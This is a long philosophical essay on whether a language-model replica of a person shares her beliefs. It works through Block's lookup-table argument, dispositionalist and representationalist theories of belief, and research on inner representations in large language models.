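Block was criticising a view about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all. Alan Turing had proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block thought a definition of intelligence shouldn't depend on a judge, who might be easy to fool or might reject an intelligent machine for its mechanical style. He therefore considered a stricter definition, on which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond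 sensibly to whatever anyone types. He chose "capacity" because an intelligent person may be paralysed or may prefer to seem stupid. This definition is about as demanding as a purely verbal standard can be, so a counterexample to it also threatens premise (3).

### The string-searching machine

Block builds his counterexample in steps:

1. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so many of them in an hour, so there is a finite number of possible hour-long conversations.
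2. In some of these conversations, one party responds sensibly throughout. A large team could in principle list them all and record the list on tape.
3. A visitor types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
4. The visitor types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It continues like this for an hour.
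5. The machine therefore has the capacity to respond sensibly to anything the visitor types.
6. But it only compares strings of letters with a list, and Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
7. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. But if Martians traded with us and wrote for our journals, he would think it chauvinistic to deny their intelligence because their psychological mechanisms differed from ours. His argument excludes looking up stored answers but leaves open many other ways of producing intelligent behaviour. It therefore gives no reason to deny that Schwitzgebel's alien finds plaid dungarees hideous, unless the alien produces its behaviour by looking up stored responses.

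If Block's argument works, it applies to a robot that matches all of a person's behaviour as well as to a machine that matches all of their speech. He argues that sights and sounds can be measured with finite precision without missing any difference that would affect how a person reacts. The number of possible sequences of stimuli in a given time is then also finite, so the robot could look up a movement for each one.

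### A table of Marta

Block suggests that the programmers give their machine a personality, such as his Aunt Bertha's. They might use a psychological theory of her to decide exactly what she would say. Suppose somebody with unlimited time and a perfect theory of Marta does the same for her. For every point in every possible hour-long conversation, they work out what she would say next and store it in a table. Where she might give any of several answers, they store each one with its probability.

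For an hour, this table matches Marta better than any existing replica. If the visitor reports a sewage leak, the machine moves to the part of the table for conversations in which Marta has heard about the leak, and prints a warning. If the visitor asks it to prove its friendship by calling the pool deadly, it prints whatever joke Marta would make. It also seems to meet all five of Schwitzgebel's conditions for a belief\*. Its answers are consistent, it mentions the pool when the pool is relevant, and it drops its recommendation only when the visitor provides new evidence. Its current place in the table is also a state that makes some later outputs more likely than others.

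If premise (3) is true, the machine shares Marta's belief that the pool is safe. Most people would find that hard to accept. The machine never works out, for instance, that rain washes sewage into the river. It finds the entry that follows "it poured all night" the same way it finds every other entry.

### Larger than the universe

Nobody could build such a table. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the number of strings 100 words long is

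20,000¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole conversation, we would need about 10³⁵⁰ universes to store every possible 100-word conversation, and 100 words take less than a minute to say.

Most of these strings are gibberish, and the table can omit any in which Marta's side of the conversation isn't sensible, but it must have a response to anything the visitor might type. If 50 of the 100 words are the visitor's, that means 20,000⁵⁰ ≈ 10²¹⁵ possible inputs. A visitor who always chose from ten sensible next words could still produce 10⁵⁰ inputs in 50 words and 10¹⁰⁰ in 100. Block estimated that an hour-long test would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

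He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a single conceivable exception refutes such a claim. He adds that physics might even allow the machine if matter were infinitely divisible, because a tape the size of a human head could then store an unlimited amount.

One reply is that intuitions about impossible cases are unreliable. When people imagine the table, they probably picture a filing cabinet, and nobody has experience judging objects with 10²¹⁵ entries. But Block attributes the intuition to the simplicity of the machine's processing, and adding entries doesn't make the processing less simple. Dispositionalists also can't easily object to impossible cases in general, since Schwitzgebel uses one, a believer made of balsa wood, to explain his own view.

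The objection works better for someone who wants a useful concept of belief than for someone who wants an exact definition. By Schwitzgebel's practical standard, a concept that fails only for objects larger than the universe might work very well for every machine we will ever encounter.

Dennett suggested amending the definition instead, so that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly *in a way that averts an exponential explosion of search*. The resources needed must not multiply with each further step of the conversation. This excludes the table, but Block points out that it puts a condition on inner processing, which concedes his main point. He also thinks the condition is ambiguous. Some version of his machine might meet it if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but human beings might fail it if a system has to avoid the explosion altogether.

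Another response, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, locates the fault in the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If that is right, a behaviourist can deny that the machine is intelligent without looking inside it. One difference might be that the table runs out after an hour, whereas Marta could continue. Block answers that programmers could make a table for a test of any fixed length, and that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years. We could say that Marta would go on indefinitely if she had unlimited memory and never got bored, but that is a claim about her memory and motivation, which behaviourists wanted to leave out.

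### Who did the thinking?

A different reply is that the table's maker did the thinking. Block largely agrees. If his machine prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it for that conversation. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are not evidence that he is brilliant himself.

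On this view, a visitor who consults the table learns what Marta believes, much as someone might from a letter. This explains why the table's answers sound thoughtful, but it doesn't fully explain why the table does no thinking. Block imagines the same machine coming into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers. He holds that it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary.

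A replica should therefore not be dismissed just because its opinions came from someone else, since many of Marta's came from her parents and teachers. Block allows that if engineers build a machine that learns and solves problems, the intelligence it shows is its own. The relevant difference is that somebody chose each of the table's answers individually, whereas a fine-tuned replica has to answer questions that neither Marta nor the programmer considered. Dennett's replica, for example, did not simply repeat passages from his books.

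Block also describes a machine that computes the movements of every particle in a person's body and uses the result to control a robot. Another version reasons from a description of the person's psychology. Block illustrates it with a small person inside the robot who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing the psychology of the person the robot copies. When someone asks the robot for its favourite philosopher, the small person works out which noise the original person would make, and the robot says "Heraclitus".

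Block argues that a machine like this arguably does no thinking of its own, though he admits his argument is incomplete. A replica that only predicts what Marta would say resembles this machine, but its processing is more complex than the table's. If the replica simulated Marta's neurons, damage to part of the simulation could make it forget what she would forget after a similar injury. Someone who denies that the table shares Marta's beliefs because its processing is too simple therefore needs a different reason to deny that the simulation does.

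### Accepting that the table believes

A dispositionalist can also accept the result. If belief consists only in dispositions to behave, and text-only dispositions are enough, then a table with all of Marta's verbal dispositions believes what she believes. The dispositionalist can add that this sounds absurd only because the look-up tables we have seen, such as phone books, lack nearly all of these dispositions.

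An interpretivist who follows Dennett could likewise say that the machine shares Marta's beliefs. Anyone who knew her beliefs could easily predict much of the machine's output, whereas nobody could predict it by reading through 10²¹⁵ entries. ELIZA makes mistakes that are easier to predict by assuming its replies are canned than by assuming it has beliefs, but this machine makes no such mistakes.

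Other dispositionalists don't have to accept that the table has beliefs. Wide dispositionalists can treat it as they would any other replica without conscious experiences, as an in-between case at best. Narrow dispositionalists who include cognitive dispositions can ask whether moving from one entry to another counts as drawing a conclusion. Schwitzgebel's belief\* seems harder to deny to the table, because the only cognitive dispositions it includes are those we can describe in terms of behaviour.

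So the table is a serious problem for anyone who defends premise (3) as a truth about the concept of belief. It is less of a problem for someone who ascribes beliefs for practical purposes. Accepting it commits neither of them to saying that a real, much smaller machine has beliefs.

### Putnam's super-Spartans

The table has the behaviour but apparently not the mental state. As Block explains, Hilary Putnam imagined the opposite case, a community of perfect actors called "super-super-spartans" who feel pain but have none of the dispositions that behaviourists associate with it. They don't wince, cry out or admit to being hurt. If such people are possible, no behavioural disposition is necessary for pain. People who perfectly pretended to be in pain would show that none is sufficient either.

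The example applies only partly to belief. Marta might hide her belief that the pool is safe by never swimming there or recommending it. She would still have the belief, so no particular outward behaviour is necessary for a belief. Schwitzgebel accepts this, because her wish to hide the belief excuses the missing behaviour. She would also still be disposed to conclude, even if only privately, that her grandchildren were in no danger there.

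To make the case fully parallel, we would have to remove that disposition too. Pain is still recognisable after all the dispositions to behave have gone, because it still hurts. But if Marta drew no conclusions from the idea that the pool is safe, felt no surprise at evidence against it and could not use it in any plan, it is hard to say what would remain of her belief. A representationalist might answer that the information would still be stored in her head, but even they may hesitate to call it a belief if it could not affect her other thoughts.

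The example does show that a mismatch in speech can mislead as much as a match. If a developer stopped Marta's replica from discussing water safety, its silence would not prove that it lacked her belief about the pool.

### A language of one hundred sentences

The argument so far has treated what a system says and how it works separately. An example from Gareth Evans suggests that inner structure can show up as further dispositions. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, describes a language with ten names and ten predicates, in which each of the 100 sentences combines one name with one predicate. If "a" names John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald.

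Two imaginary speakers of this language, Lena and Walter, store what they know differently. Lena has 100 entries, one for the meaning of each sentence. Walter has 20 entries, one for each word, and a rule that a sentence is true if the thing named fits the predicate. Both understand all 100 sentences and would give the same answers to any question about what a sentence means, but they learn and forget in different patterns.

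| What happens | Lena, with 100 sentence entries | Walter, with 20 word entries and a rule |
|---|---|---|
| One entry disappears | Loses 1 sentence | Loses 10 sentences |
| Two entries disappear (in Walter's case, a name and a predicate) | Loses 2 sentences | Loses 19 sentences |
| A teacher explains one sentence with a new name and a familiar predicate | Gains 1 sentence | Gains 10 sentences |
| A beginner learns the whole language | Needs all 100 sentences | Needs as few as 10, if each word appears once |

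Walter loses 19 sentences in the second row because one of the 20 affected sentences contains both words. Evans thought that patterns like these would be evidence about the states that cause a speaker to understand each sentence. Two such states work together whenever Walter understands a sentence, and each of them helps to explain his understanding of ten sentences. (Evans counted 20 states and gave the rule none of its own, which Wright regards as a flaw in his account.)

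A dispositionalist can accept all of this without abandoning dispositions. Walter, unlike Lena, is disposed to lose ten sentences if he forgets a name. Dispositions like this one, to gain, lose or change other dispositions, are easy to miss because everyday speech doesn't reveal them. If they belong to the relevant profile, Marta's table doesn't fully match her. Deleting one of its entries would change one answer in one conversation, but if Marta forgot that the pool existed, she would recommend it in far fewer conversations.

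But some of the extra dispositions are not verbal. If a visitor teaches the table a new place name in conversation, its later answers will use the name correctly, because Marta's would. To show that it is a table, someone has to interfere with its memory directly, or change its output in one conversation and see whether its answers in others change. The extra dispositions therefore do not support premise (3), since two systems could agree in every conversation and still differ in how they break down.

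The pattern of what a speaker forgets can also mislead us about how the speaker stores information. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes a case from Martin Davies in which a speaker stores 100 sentence meanings separately, in a grid of ten rows and ten columns. Each cell needs two kinds of nutrient to work. If each row has its own supply of one nutrient and each column has its own supply of the other, blocking a single supply will wipe out ten related sentences at once. The speaker then loses sentences in the same pattern as Walter, despite storing each meaning separately like Lena.

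Davies therefore looked at revision as well as loss. If Walter learns that "a" names Jack and not John, all ten sentences containing "a" change their meaning for him. The speaker with the grid would have to correct ten cells separately, because the nutrients keep the cells alive regardless of what the cells store. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why there couldn't be an equally misleading mechanism for revision. There probably could be, at least for any short list of tests. But a mechanism that copied one correction into the right cells every time would have to keep track of which sentences contained "a", so it would have something like Walter's entry for that word.

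### Which side are language models on?

A language model cannot be a complete table. Llama 3.3 70B has about 7 × 10¹⁰ weights, while a vocabulary of 20,000 words gives 8 × 10¹² three-word strings, so the model would have too few weights even if it needed only one for each string. But a model could store many common passages and handle the rest with shallow tricks. Block suggested a similar hybrid that combined a small table with the techniques used in ELIZA.

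In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) uses Davies's account of tacit knowledge to test whether a system does more than look up stored answers. Davies defined tacit knowledge of a rule as a state that guides behaviour although the system doesn't state the rule explicitly, and he gave three requirements. The inputs and outputs must have meanings. Inputs that are alike in meaning must share some property that the system can respond to. Most importantly, answers that belong together must have a common cause, such as a single component that helps to produce every answer about the Eiffel Tower's location. A system that had memorised each question and answer separately would fail the third requirement.

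Davies doubted that neural networks could meet the requirement about shared properties, because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. The pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" may differ from the pattern in "drinking coffee". Budding replies that the patterns don't need to match exactly. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. This similarity can be enough to send related questions through the same processing.

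Budding's main evidence for a common cause comes from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on an early language model, GPT-J. They identified a part of the network that seemed to supply a fact and changed its weights so that it supplied a different one, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The change usually carried over to paraphrases of the original question and did not affect most unrelated facts. Similarly, changing Walter's entry for a name affects every sentence containing that name, whereas changing one of Lena's entries affects only one sentence.

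Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread, and others affected unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that editing other places in the network worked about as well, so the method for locating a fact doesn't reliably identify the best place to change it. A single fact may also depend on several layers. Still, the results are hard to explain if the model stored every wording separately.

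The experiments that trained models on false claims support the same conclusion, since the models used those claims in tasks that their training documents did not describe. In this respect, the models learned more like Walter than like Lena, although they did not apply every claim consistently.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether language models work entirely by memorisation and "stochastic table look-up" (look-up with an element of chance) or partly by processing inner representations. Yetman argues that look-up cannot explain some important cases and that representations are the only plausible alternative. On Yetman's account, a state of a system represents something if it meets four conditions, which we can illustrate with a state inside Marta's replica that might represent heavy rain.

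- *It carries information about rain.* Yetman measures this with mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all conversations mention heavy rain, and that the state is active in 90% of those and 10% of the others. Then H(X) is 1 bit, H(X|Y) is about 0.47 bits, and the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether the conversation mentions rain.
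- *The replica can use that information.* If a researcher switches the state on, the replica's advice should change as it would if it had rained. Yetman's comparison is a map of Toronto, which someone can use to find their way but could also use to soak up spilled milk. Only navigation uses what the map represents.
- *Using it allows the replica to respond robustly.* The replica should give appropriate advice whether the visitor mentions a downpour, a storm or a flooded garden.
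- *The state plays a causal role in producing those responses.* It has to be part of what leads to the warning, and not just a by-product of reading the word "rain".

The lookup table for Marta would have trouble meeting the last condition. The machine's current place in the table carries information about everything the visitor has typed, including any mention of rain. But each conversation that mentions rain leads to a different place, and no single component plays the same role in all of them.

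Yetman claims only that representations *partly* drive the behaviour of language models, so a replica may recall one answer from memory and work out another. It might have memorised the sentence "The pool below the weir is safe" from Marta's columns but reason flexibly about tides. A researcher could test this by changing what produces that sentence in the replica and then asking it to plan a swimming lesson. If it still books the pool, the sentence was probably stored on its own. If it moves the lesson elsewhere, something that helps produce the sentence also guides its plans.

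Even a common cause would not be enough for belief. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge amounts to anything stronger, and Evans denied that it was belief. He compared a rat that avoids a poisonous food with a person who believes that the food is poisonous. Wright gives examples of what the person can do with this belief, such as keeping the food away from family members, taking small doses to build up resistance, or using it to incapacitate themselves and avoid an obligation. The rat only avoids the food. A state that only produced sentences praising the pool would be more like the rat's. It would be more like Marta's belief if the replica also used it to plan a lesson, spot a mistake in the council's safety report and, if someone asked for help keeping the pool quiet, suggest a lie that would put other swimmers off.

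## Why do representationalists deny that matched speech proves shared belief?

Marta can use her belief about the pool to plan a swim, correct the council's report or mislead other swimmers. Representationalists explain this by saying that all of these activities draw on one stored state, which is the belief, and that what Marta says is one of its effects. A replica that says the same things may contain a similar state, or it may produce the words in some other way. Matched speech is therefore evidence of a shared belief, but not proof.

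### Representations and the "belief box"

For Fodor, a representation of *p* counts as a belief only if it plays a "belief-like" role in the believer's thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an imaginary robot that stores a machine-language sentence meaning that water is H₂O. When someone asks which elements water contains, the robot retrieves the sentence, combines it with others and answers.

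Fodor also thought that these representations have parts that a thinker can recombine. Someone who can think that the council sued the water company can normally also think that the water company sued the council. People can also think thoughts they have never had before, such as that elephants despise bowling. Both facts are easy to explain if thoughts are built from reusable parts, like Walter's 20 word entries, but would be surprising if each thought were a separate state with no parts in common, like Lena's 100 sentence entries.

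In 2018, the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defended Fodor's approach with evidence from psychology, which Ludwig summarises in the lecture slides *Dispositionalism, Yay!*. In a card-sorting experiment from 1956, people were faster and made fewer mistakes when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both instructions produce the same pile. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that people represent the second task with two negations, which take extra work to apply. In a later experiment, people read sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". A "3" flashed too briefly to notice made them quicker to respond to an "8", but a flashed "8" did not speed up their response to a "3". They seemed to draw the inference automatically, from the structure of the sentence.

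A dispositionalist can include speed and mistakes in the profile of a belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that this restates the result without explaining why one instruction slows people down. Either way, the card experiment shows that differently structured representations can produce the same output, and output is all that a transcript of Marta's replica records.

Some representationalists think beliefs are more like maps than sentences. If Marta learns that the sewage outfall is a mile further upstream than she thought, she doesn't seem to work out separately how far it is from the weir, the pool and the campsite. Moving one point on a map changes all these distances at once. Inconsistent beliefs are harder to represent on a map than in sentences, since a single map cannot easily put the outfall in two places. A map and a sentence can both place the outfall above the weir, so a replica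 could presumably share the content of Marta's belief without storing it in the same format.

Philosophers often say that someone who believes *p* has *p* in the "belief box", a metaphor that Fodor did much to develop. For Fodor, someone who believes the pool is safe, someone who hopes it is and someone who doubts it all have a representation with the same content but use it differently, as if each had put it in a different box. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that the metaphor only marks how believing a claim differs from other attitudes towards it, such as supposing or imagining it, and doesn't say where beliefs are. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that people literally store beliefs, in the sense that computers store data, but they dislike the metaphor because it suggests a single container.

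So a replica needs more than a representation with the right content to share Marta's belief. If it represents the pool as safe only while writing a short story set there, it does not believe that the pool is safe.

### How people acquire, store and change beliefs

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are "psychofunctionalists", who hold that believing is whatever relation to a representation fits the generalisations psychologists discover about how people acquire, store and change beliefs. Dispositionalists define a belief by its effects, but psychofunctionalists also include its causes. A replica's state could therefore have all the effects of Marta's belief and still not meet their definition, because it arose or changed in the wrong way.

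Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main example is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when something conflicts with what they believe. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a dull knob-turning task, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was fun. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 was not, so the people paid $1, who didn't want to think of themselves as liars, came to believe that the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that beliefs follow laws nobody would guess from common sense, and that only a theory of stored states can explain these laws.

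The evidence for this law is weaker than it was in 2018. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced Compliance Paradigm* (Vaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest replication of this type of experiment, in which students wrote essays that went against their own views. Students who had a choice about this changed their attitudes no more than students who had little choice, although the theory predicts that having a choice makes the conflict harder to excuse. Those who argued against their own views did differ in attitude from those who wrote a neutral essay. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* quotes one of the researchers as saying that some of the results tend to support the theory's core hypothesis. But people may also persuade themselves by writing an argument. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers and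 colleagues, 2024) discusses whether the experiment failed to make students feel that they had a choice.

Even if the law holds for people, it is doubtful that every believer must obey it. Suppose a tourist board pays Marta a token fee to write that a dull stretch of the river is beautiful, and she comes to find it beautiful. A replica fine-tuned on her article might learn from the text to praise the same stretch. Marta and the replica would give the same answers before and after the change, but only Marta would have changed her mind to relieve discomfort. If dissonance were part of the definition of belief, the replica's state would not be a belief. But then a person who calmly accepted all unwelcome evidence would have no beliefs either, which is implausible. Dissonance looks more like a fact about how people manage their beliefs than part of what belief is.

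Mandelbaum also argues that people believe a claim as soon as they take it in, and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. Psychologists call this the Spinozan theory, after Baruch Spinoza. The Cartesian alternative, after René Descartes, is that people first understand a claim and then accept or reject it. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues compared the two theories in the early 1990s by labelling statements as true or false and limiting the attention people could give them. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, distracted people were more likely to remember false statements as true than true statements as false. A Spinozan would expect this, because distraction interferes with rejecting a claim but not with accepting it.

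*Illusory implications* adds three experiments in which people came across a claim incidentally, such as that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903. This affected how true they later rated related statements, such as the false statement that the race continued during the world wars. Ratings rose for some statements and fell for others, depending on what the claim implied. Mere familiarity would have raised them all, so people had done more than get used to the words.

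A Cartesian can still say that memory holds some claims without marking them true or false. *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* describes this model, in which a stored claim can carry a "true" tag, a "false" tag or no tag. On Mandelbaum's view, anyone who reads that dogs are made of paper believes it, at least briefly. *Biased by our imaginings* objects that if we use "belief" in such a non-standard way, calling something a belief no longer helps to explain how it behaves.

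The dispute matters for replicas because they take in so much text. If encountering a claim were enough for a language model to believe it, Marta's replica would share her belief about the pool, but it would also share the opposing beliefs of every reader who wrote to the newspaper to disagree. To share her belief in any interesting sense, the replica has to treat "the pool is safe" differently from claims it has stored as false or as somebody's opinion.

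### Beliefs in separate fragments

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think people store beliefs in many separate fragments that can contradict one another. David Lewis, for example, recalled believing that a street in Princeton was roughly parallel to a nearby railway, and also that one ran north–south and the other east–west. If he stored these beliefs in different fragments and rarely used them together, he could have kept them all for years without noticing the conflict.

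The idea that beliefs are stored in separate fragments gives representationalists an answer to Schwitzgebel's in-between cases. Juliet, the professor whose conduct falls short of her egalitarian views, would have two contradictory beliefs in two fragments. She retrieves the egalitarian one when she argues or makes plans, and the other affects her quick reactions to students. Ben, who drives towards a bridge he knows is closed, has the right belief but fails to retrieve it in time.

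The evidence for fragments is less direct than the experiments on acceptance, because it comes from the same cases that led Schwitzgebel to his own account. Ludwig asks how different a set of inconsistent fragments is from a dispositional profile with conflicting parts. One difference is in what the two theories imply about how beliefs change. If Juliet has two stored beliefs, a new argument for equality might strengthen one and leave the other unchanged. A dispositionalist can accept that outcome but has no particular reason to expect it.

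If beliefs are fragmented, matched speech is evidence only about the fragments that speech draws on. A model that perfectly reproduces Juliet's lectures might share her egalitarian belief but have nothing corresponding to the belief behind her grading. The model could also be fragmented itself. It might retrieve "the pool is safe" when a question mentions Marta's name or the weir, and general advice against river swimming when it mentions neither.

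### How much a match can establish

An example with invented numbers helps show what representationalists are resisting. Suppose there are three possibilities for what is inside a replica, and we consider them about equally likely before testing it. We then find that the replica matches Marta in a long series of conversations.

| What the replica contains | Probability before the test | Chance of a match in that case | Probability after the match |
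|---|---|---|---|
| A belief-like state with the content "the pool is safe" | 30% | 80% | 46% |
| Only a state with the content "Marta holds that the pool is safe" | 30% | 80% | 46% |
| Neither | 40% | 10% | 8% |

The last column comes from Bayes's rule. For the first row, it is

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.10) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46.

The match is evidence of shared belief, raising its probability from 30% to 46%. Nearly all of the increase comes from making the third possibility unlikely. The match does not help distinguish the first possibility from the second, because it was equally likely under both, and a thousand more conversations of the same kind would not help either. Only a conversation in which the two possibilities would lead to different answers can distinguish them, such as one about a letter in which Marta takes back her columns.

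If a swimmer at the weir tells the visitor that the pool is safe, the visitor assumes that the swimmer believes it. Representationalists can accept this assumption as reasonable because human minds work in much the same way, which makes belief far more likely than the other explanations, even before any further evidence. The same assumption isn't justified for a replica, because engineers built it to produce the words.

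### Two ways to match without sharing the belief

The replica might contain no state with the content *p*. Block's lookup table is an extreme case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more ordinary one, a chess computer that almost always brings its queen out early. Its programmers gave it many specific strategies, none of which is to bring the queen out early, and the habit emerges from all of them together. A replica might recommend the pool in the same way. It might tend to name places near the weir, reassure people who sound nervous, and mention rain whenever it mentions rivers. Together, these tendencies would make it sound as if it had a settled opinion about the pool, although nothing inside it represented the pool as safe.

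Representationalists who say that the chess computer believes it should get its queen out early risk becoming dispositionalists, because they would be treating a pattern of behaviour as enough for belief. If they deny that it has this belief, they have to accept that some human "beliefs" may be habits of this kind too.

In the other case, the replica does have a relevant stored state, but its content is "Marta holds that the pool is safe", which is about a person, not the water. It would be false if Marta had changed her mind, even if the river were clean, and true if she still believed the pool was safe when the river was full of sewage. If thoughts have parts, as Fodor held, the thought about Marta contains "the pool is safe" as a part. So finding that representation inside the replica doesn't show that the replica believes the pool is safe. Someone who believes that the scouts will camp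 at the pool *if* it is safe also has a thought with this part, but may have no idea whether the pool is safe.

If such a replica matched Marta's speech for every possible input, a dispositionalist could not use its verbal dispositions to tell it apart from a replica that has a belief about the pool. Representationalists can say that the two might still differ, but whether they should depends on their theory of what gives a state its content.

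Fred Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards water with little oxygen, so on his view the magnets represent the direction of such water. He did not think bacteria have beliefs, because he thought beliefs require many such systems working together, partly shaped by learning. If developers trained a replica to predict Marta's words whether or not she was right, its inner states might have the function of indicating her opinions. Its state would then be about Marta even if no input ever revealed this. Other representationalists think a state's content depends only on what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause. If the replica's state responds to news of sewage and dry weather exactly as Marta's does, and responds to nothing about Marta herself, they have good reason to say it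 is about the pool.

### When the answer is "yes"

Representationalism does not rule out beliefs in machines. Fodor modelled the mind on a computer, and the robot with the stored sentence about water is meant to make human belief easier to understand. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that if language models can represent things in complex enough ways, they might count as believers on more theories than philosophers used to think. If Marta's replica has a state with the content that the pool is safe, and uses it as people use their beliefs, a representationalist should say that it shares her belief.

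For a representationalist, a replica could share Marta's belief about the pool without matching her speech very well. It might write stiffly, get her jokes wrong and misremember her childhood, yet have the right stored state. A more convincing replica that stored only information about Marta's opinions would not share the belief.

The replica's state would also need the same content as Marta's, and philosophers disagree about how much that requires. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ani and Sanjay both believe that salmon are fish, but Ani thinks that whales are fish too. An atomist says that they still share the belief about salmon. A holist says that the content of a belief depends on many related beliefs, so theirs are only similar. The holist can point to a more extreme Ani, who thinks that a "fish" is any animal in regular contact with Martians. She clearly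 doesn't share Sanjay's belief, and it is hard to say where the sharing stops between the two versions of Ani. If a replica has odd ideas about weirs and sewage, it can therefore share Marta's belief about the pool on an atomist view, but only approximately on a holist one.

### Which belief sent Cynthia to the fridge?

Schwitzgebel's objections to representationalism apply to people as well as to machines. His target is what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, and Schwitzgebel's *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) lists its four commitments:

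- *Presence.* Someone who believes *p* normally has a representation with the content *p* in their mind.
- *Discreteness.* The representation is normally either there or not there, and never 23% there.
- *Kinematics.* Beliefs and desires cause rational actions, and beliefs cause further beliefs, because of their specific contents.
- *Specificity.* An action or inference comes from retrieving certain particular beliefs and not others that closely resemble them.

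Suppose Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge. She also believes that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge, at least three bottles in the refrigerator door, and cheap beer in the usual place. If descriptions of the beer can vary in nine ways, such as brand, number and location, with ten options for each, she has a billion such beliefs. According to Specificity, an exact set of these beliefs caused Cynthia to get up. Schwitzgebel calls the question of which ones did so the Problem of Causal Specification, and he thinks it is a pseudo-problem that shows the theory is wrong. He compares asking it to insisting that one precisely worded sentence must state the cause of the First World War.

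A representationalist could say that Cynthia has one complex representation, perhaps a labelled map of the fridge, and that all billion sentences roughly describe it. Schwitzgebel replies that this abandons Presence, because the map only allows someone to work out *p*. If a map contains a triangle, one can work out that its angles add up to 180 degrees, but a person who knows no geometry doesn't believe this just because they have the map. A map detailed enough to cover everything would also be too big to call to mind all at once. Cynthia would have to focus on part of it, and we could ask again which part made her stand up.

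Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are less troubled by a clash with everyday descriptions of belief, which they expect because people can acquire and use representations unconsciously. They would let psychology decide which beliefs someone has. *Lack of Attitude* (2026) criticises both dispositionalism and representationalism, and treats belief ascriptions as idealised but essential for understanding people.

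The Problem of Causal Specification makes it unreasonable to require Marta and her replica to store exactly the same sentence. She might store "the pool is fine in dry weather", while the replica stores "swimmers rarely fall ill below the weir unless it has rained". Similarly, nobody would require two friends heading for the same fridge to store the same description of the beer. But the problem is a much weaker objection to distinguishing a belief about the pool from a belief about Marta, because these would differ in subject matter even if there were no fact about the exact wording of either.

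### Stored beliefs and worked-out beliefs

The other objection is that people seem to have more beliefs than they could store. Cynthia presumably believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles in her fridge, fewer than 101, fewer than 102 and so on for ever, but she can't store infinitely many representations. Representationalists therefore distinguish "core" beliefs, which people store, from "tacit" ones, which they can quickly derive from the core. If Cynthia stores the fact that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, her other beliefs about the number of bottles can be tacit.

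Schwitzgebel thinks this defense creates two new problems. Storing even 1% of Cynthia's billion beliefs about the beer would require ten million representations, so nearly all of her beliefs must be tacit, and the supposedly normal case of a stored *p* becomes rare. Treating whatever a person can quickly derive as a belief also counts too much as belief. Anyone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3 can quickly derive that 112 is not (1 + 1 + 2 = 4). Before doing the sum, most people do not seem to believe this. They are only disposed to believe it once they think about it.

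Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments can reveal the line between stored and inferred beliefs. Inference takes time, so someone who has stored the fact that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than they confirm that there are fewer than 127, which they would have to infer. They do not claim that stored beliefs are always faster, since recalling the password for a website one has not visited for years may take longer than working out whether there have been more atoms in the universe or presidents called Bush. Schwitzgebel doubts that response times could ever isolate the difference, because some sentences also take longer to understand than others. He may be right that nobody has drawn the line for beliefs about beer, but the distinction could still be real even if it is hard to test.

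Whether a replica shares a person's belief can depend on whether quick derivation is enough for tacit belief. Suppose a replica stores "Marta holds that the pool is safe" and "Marta is nearly always right about the river". It can quickly derive that the pool is safe. If that is enough for tacit belief, the replica already shares Marta's belief, though it stores only claims about her opinion and her reliability. A visitor who trusts Marta is in the same position, and most people would say that the visitor believes the pool is safe. But a replica might have the same information and never draw the conclusion, because its task only requires it to say what Marta would say. It would then be like the person who has not yet done the sum for 112. A representationalist therefore has to ask whether the replica ever concludes from Marta's opinion that the pool is safe, and uses that conclusion elsewhere.

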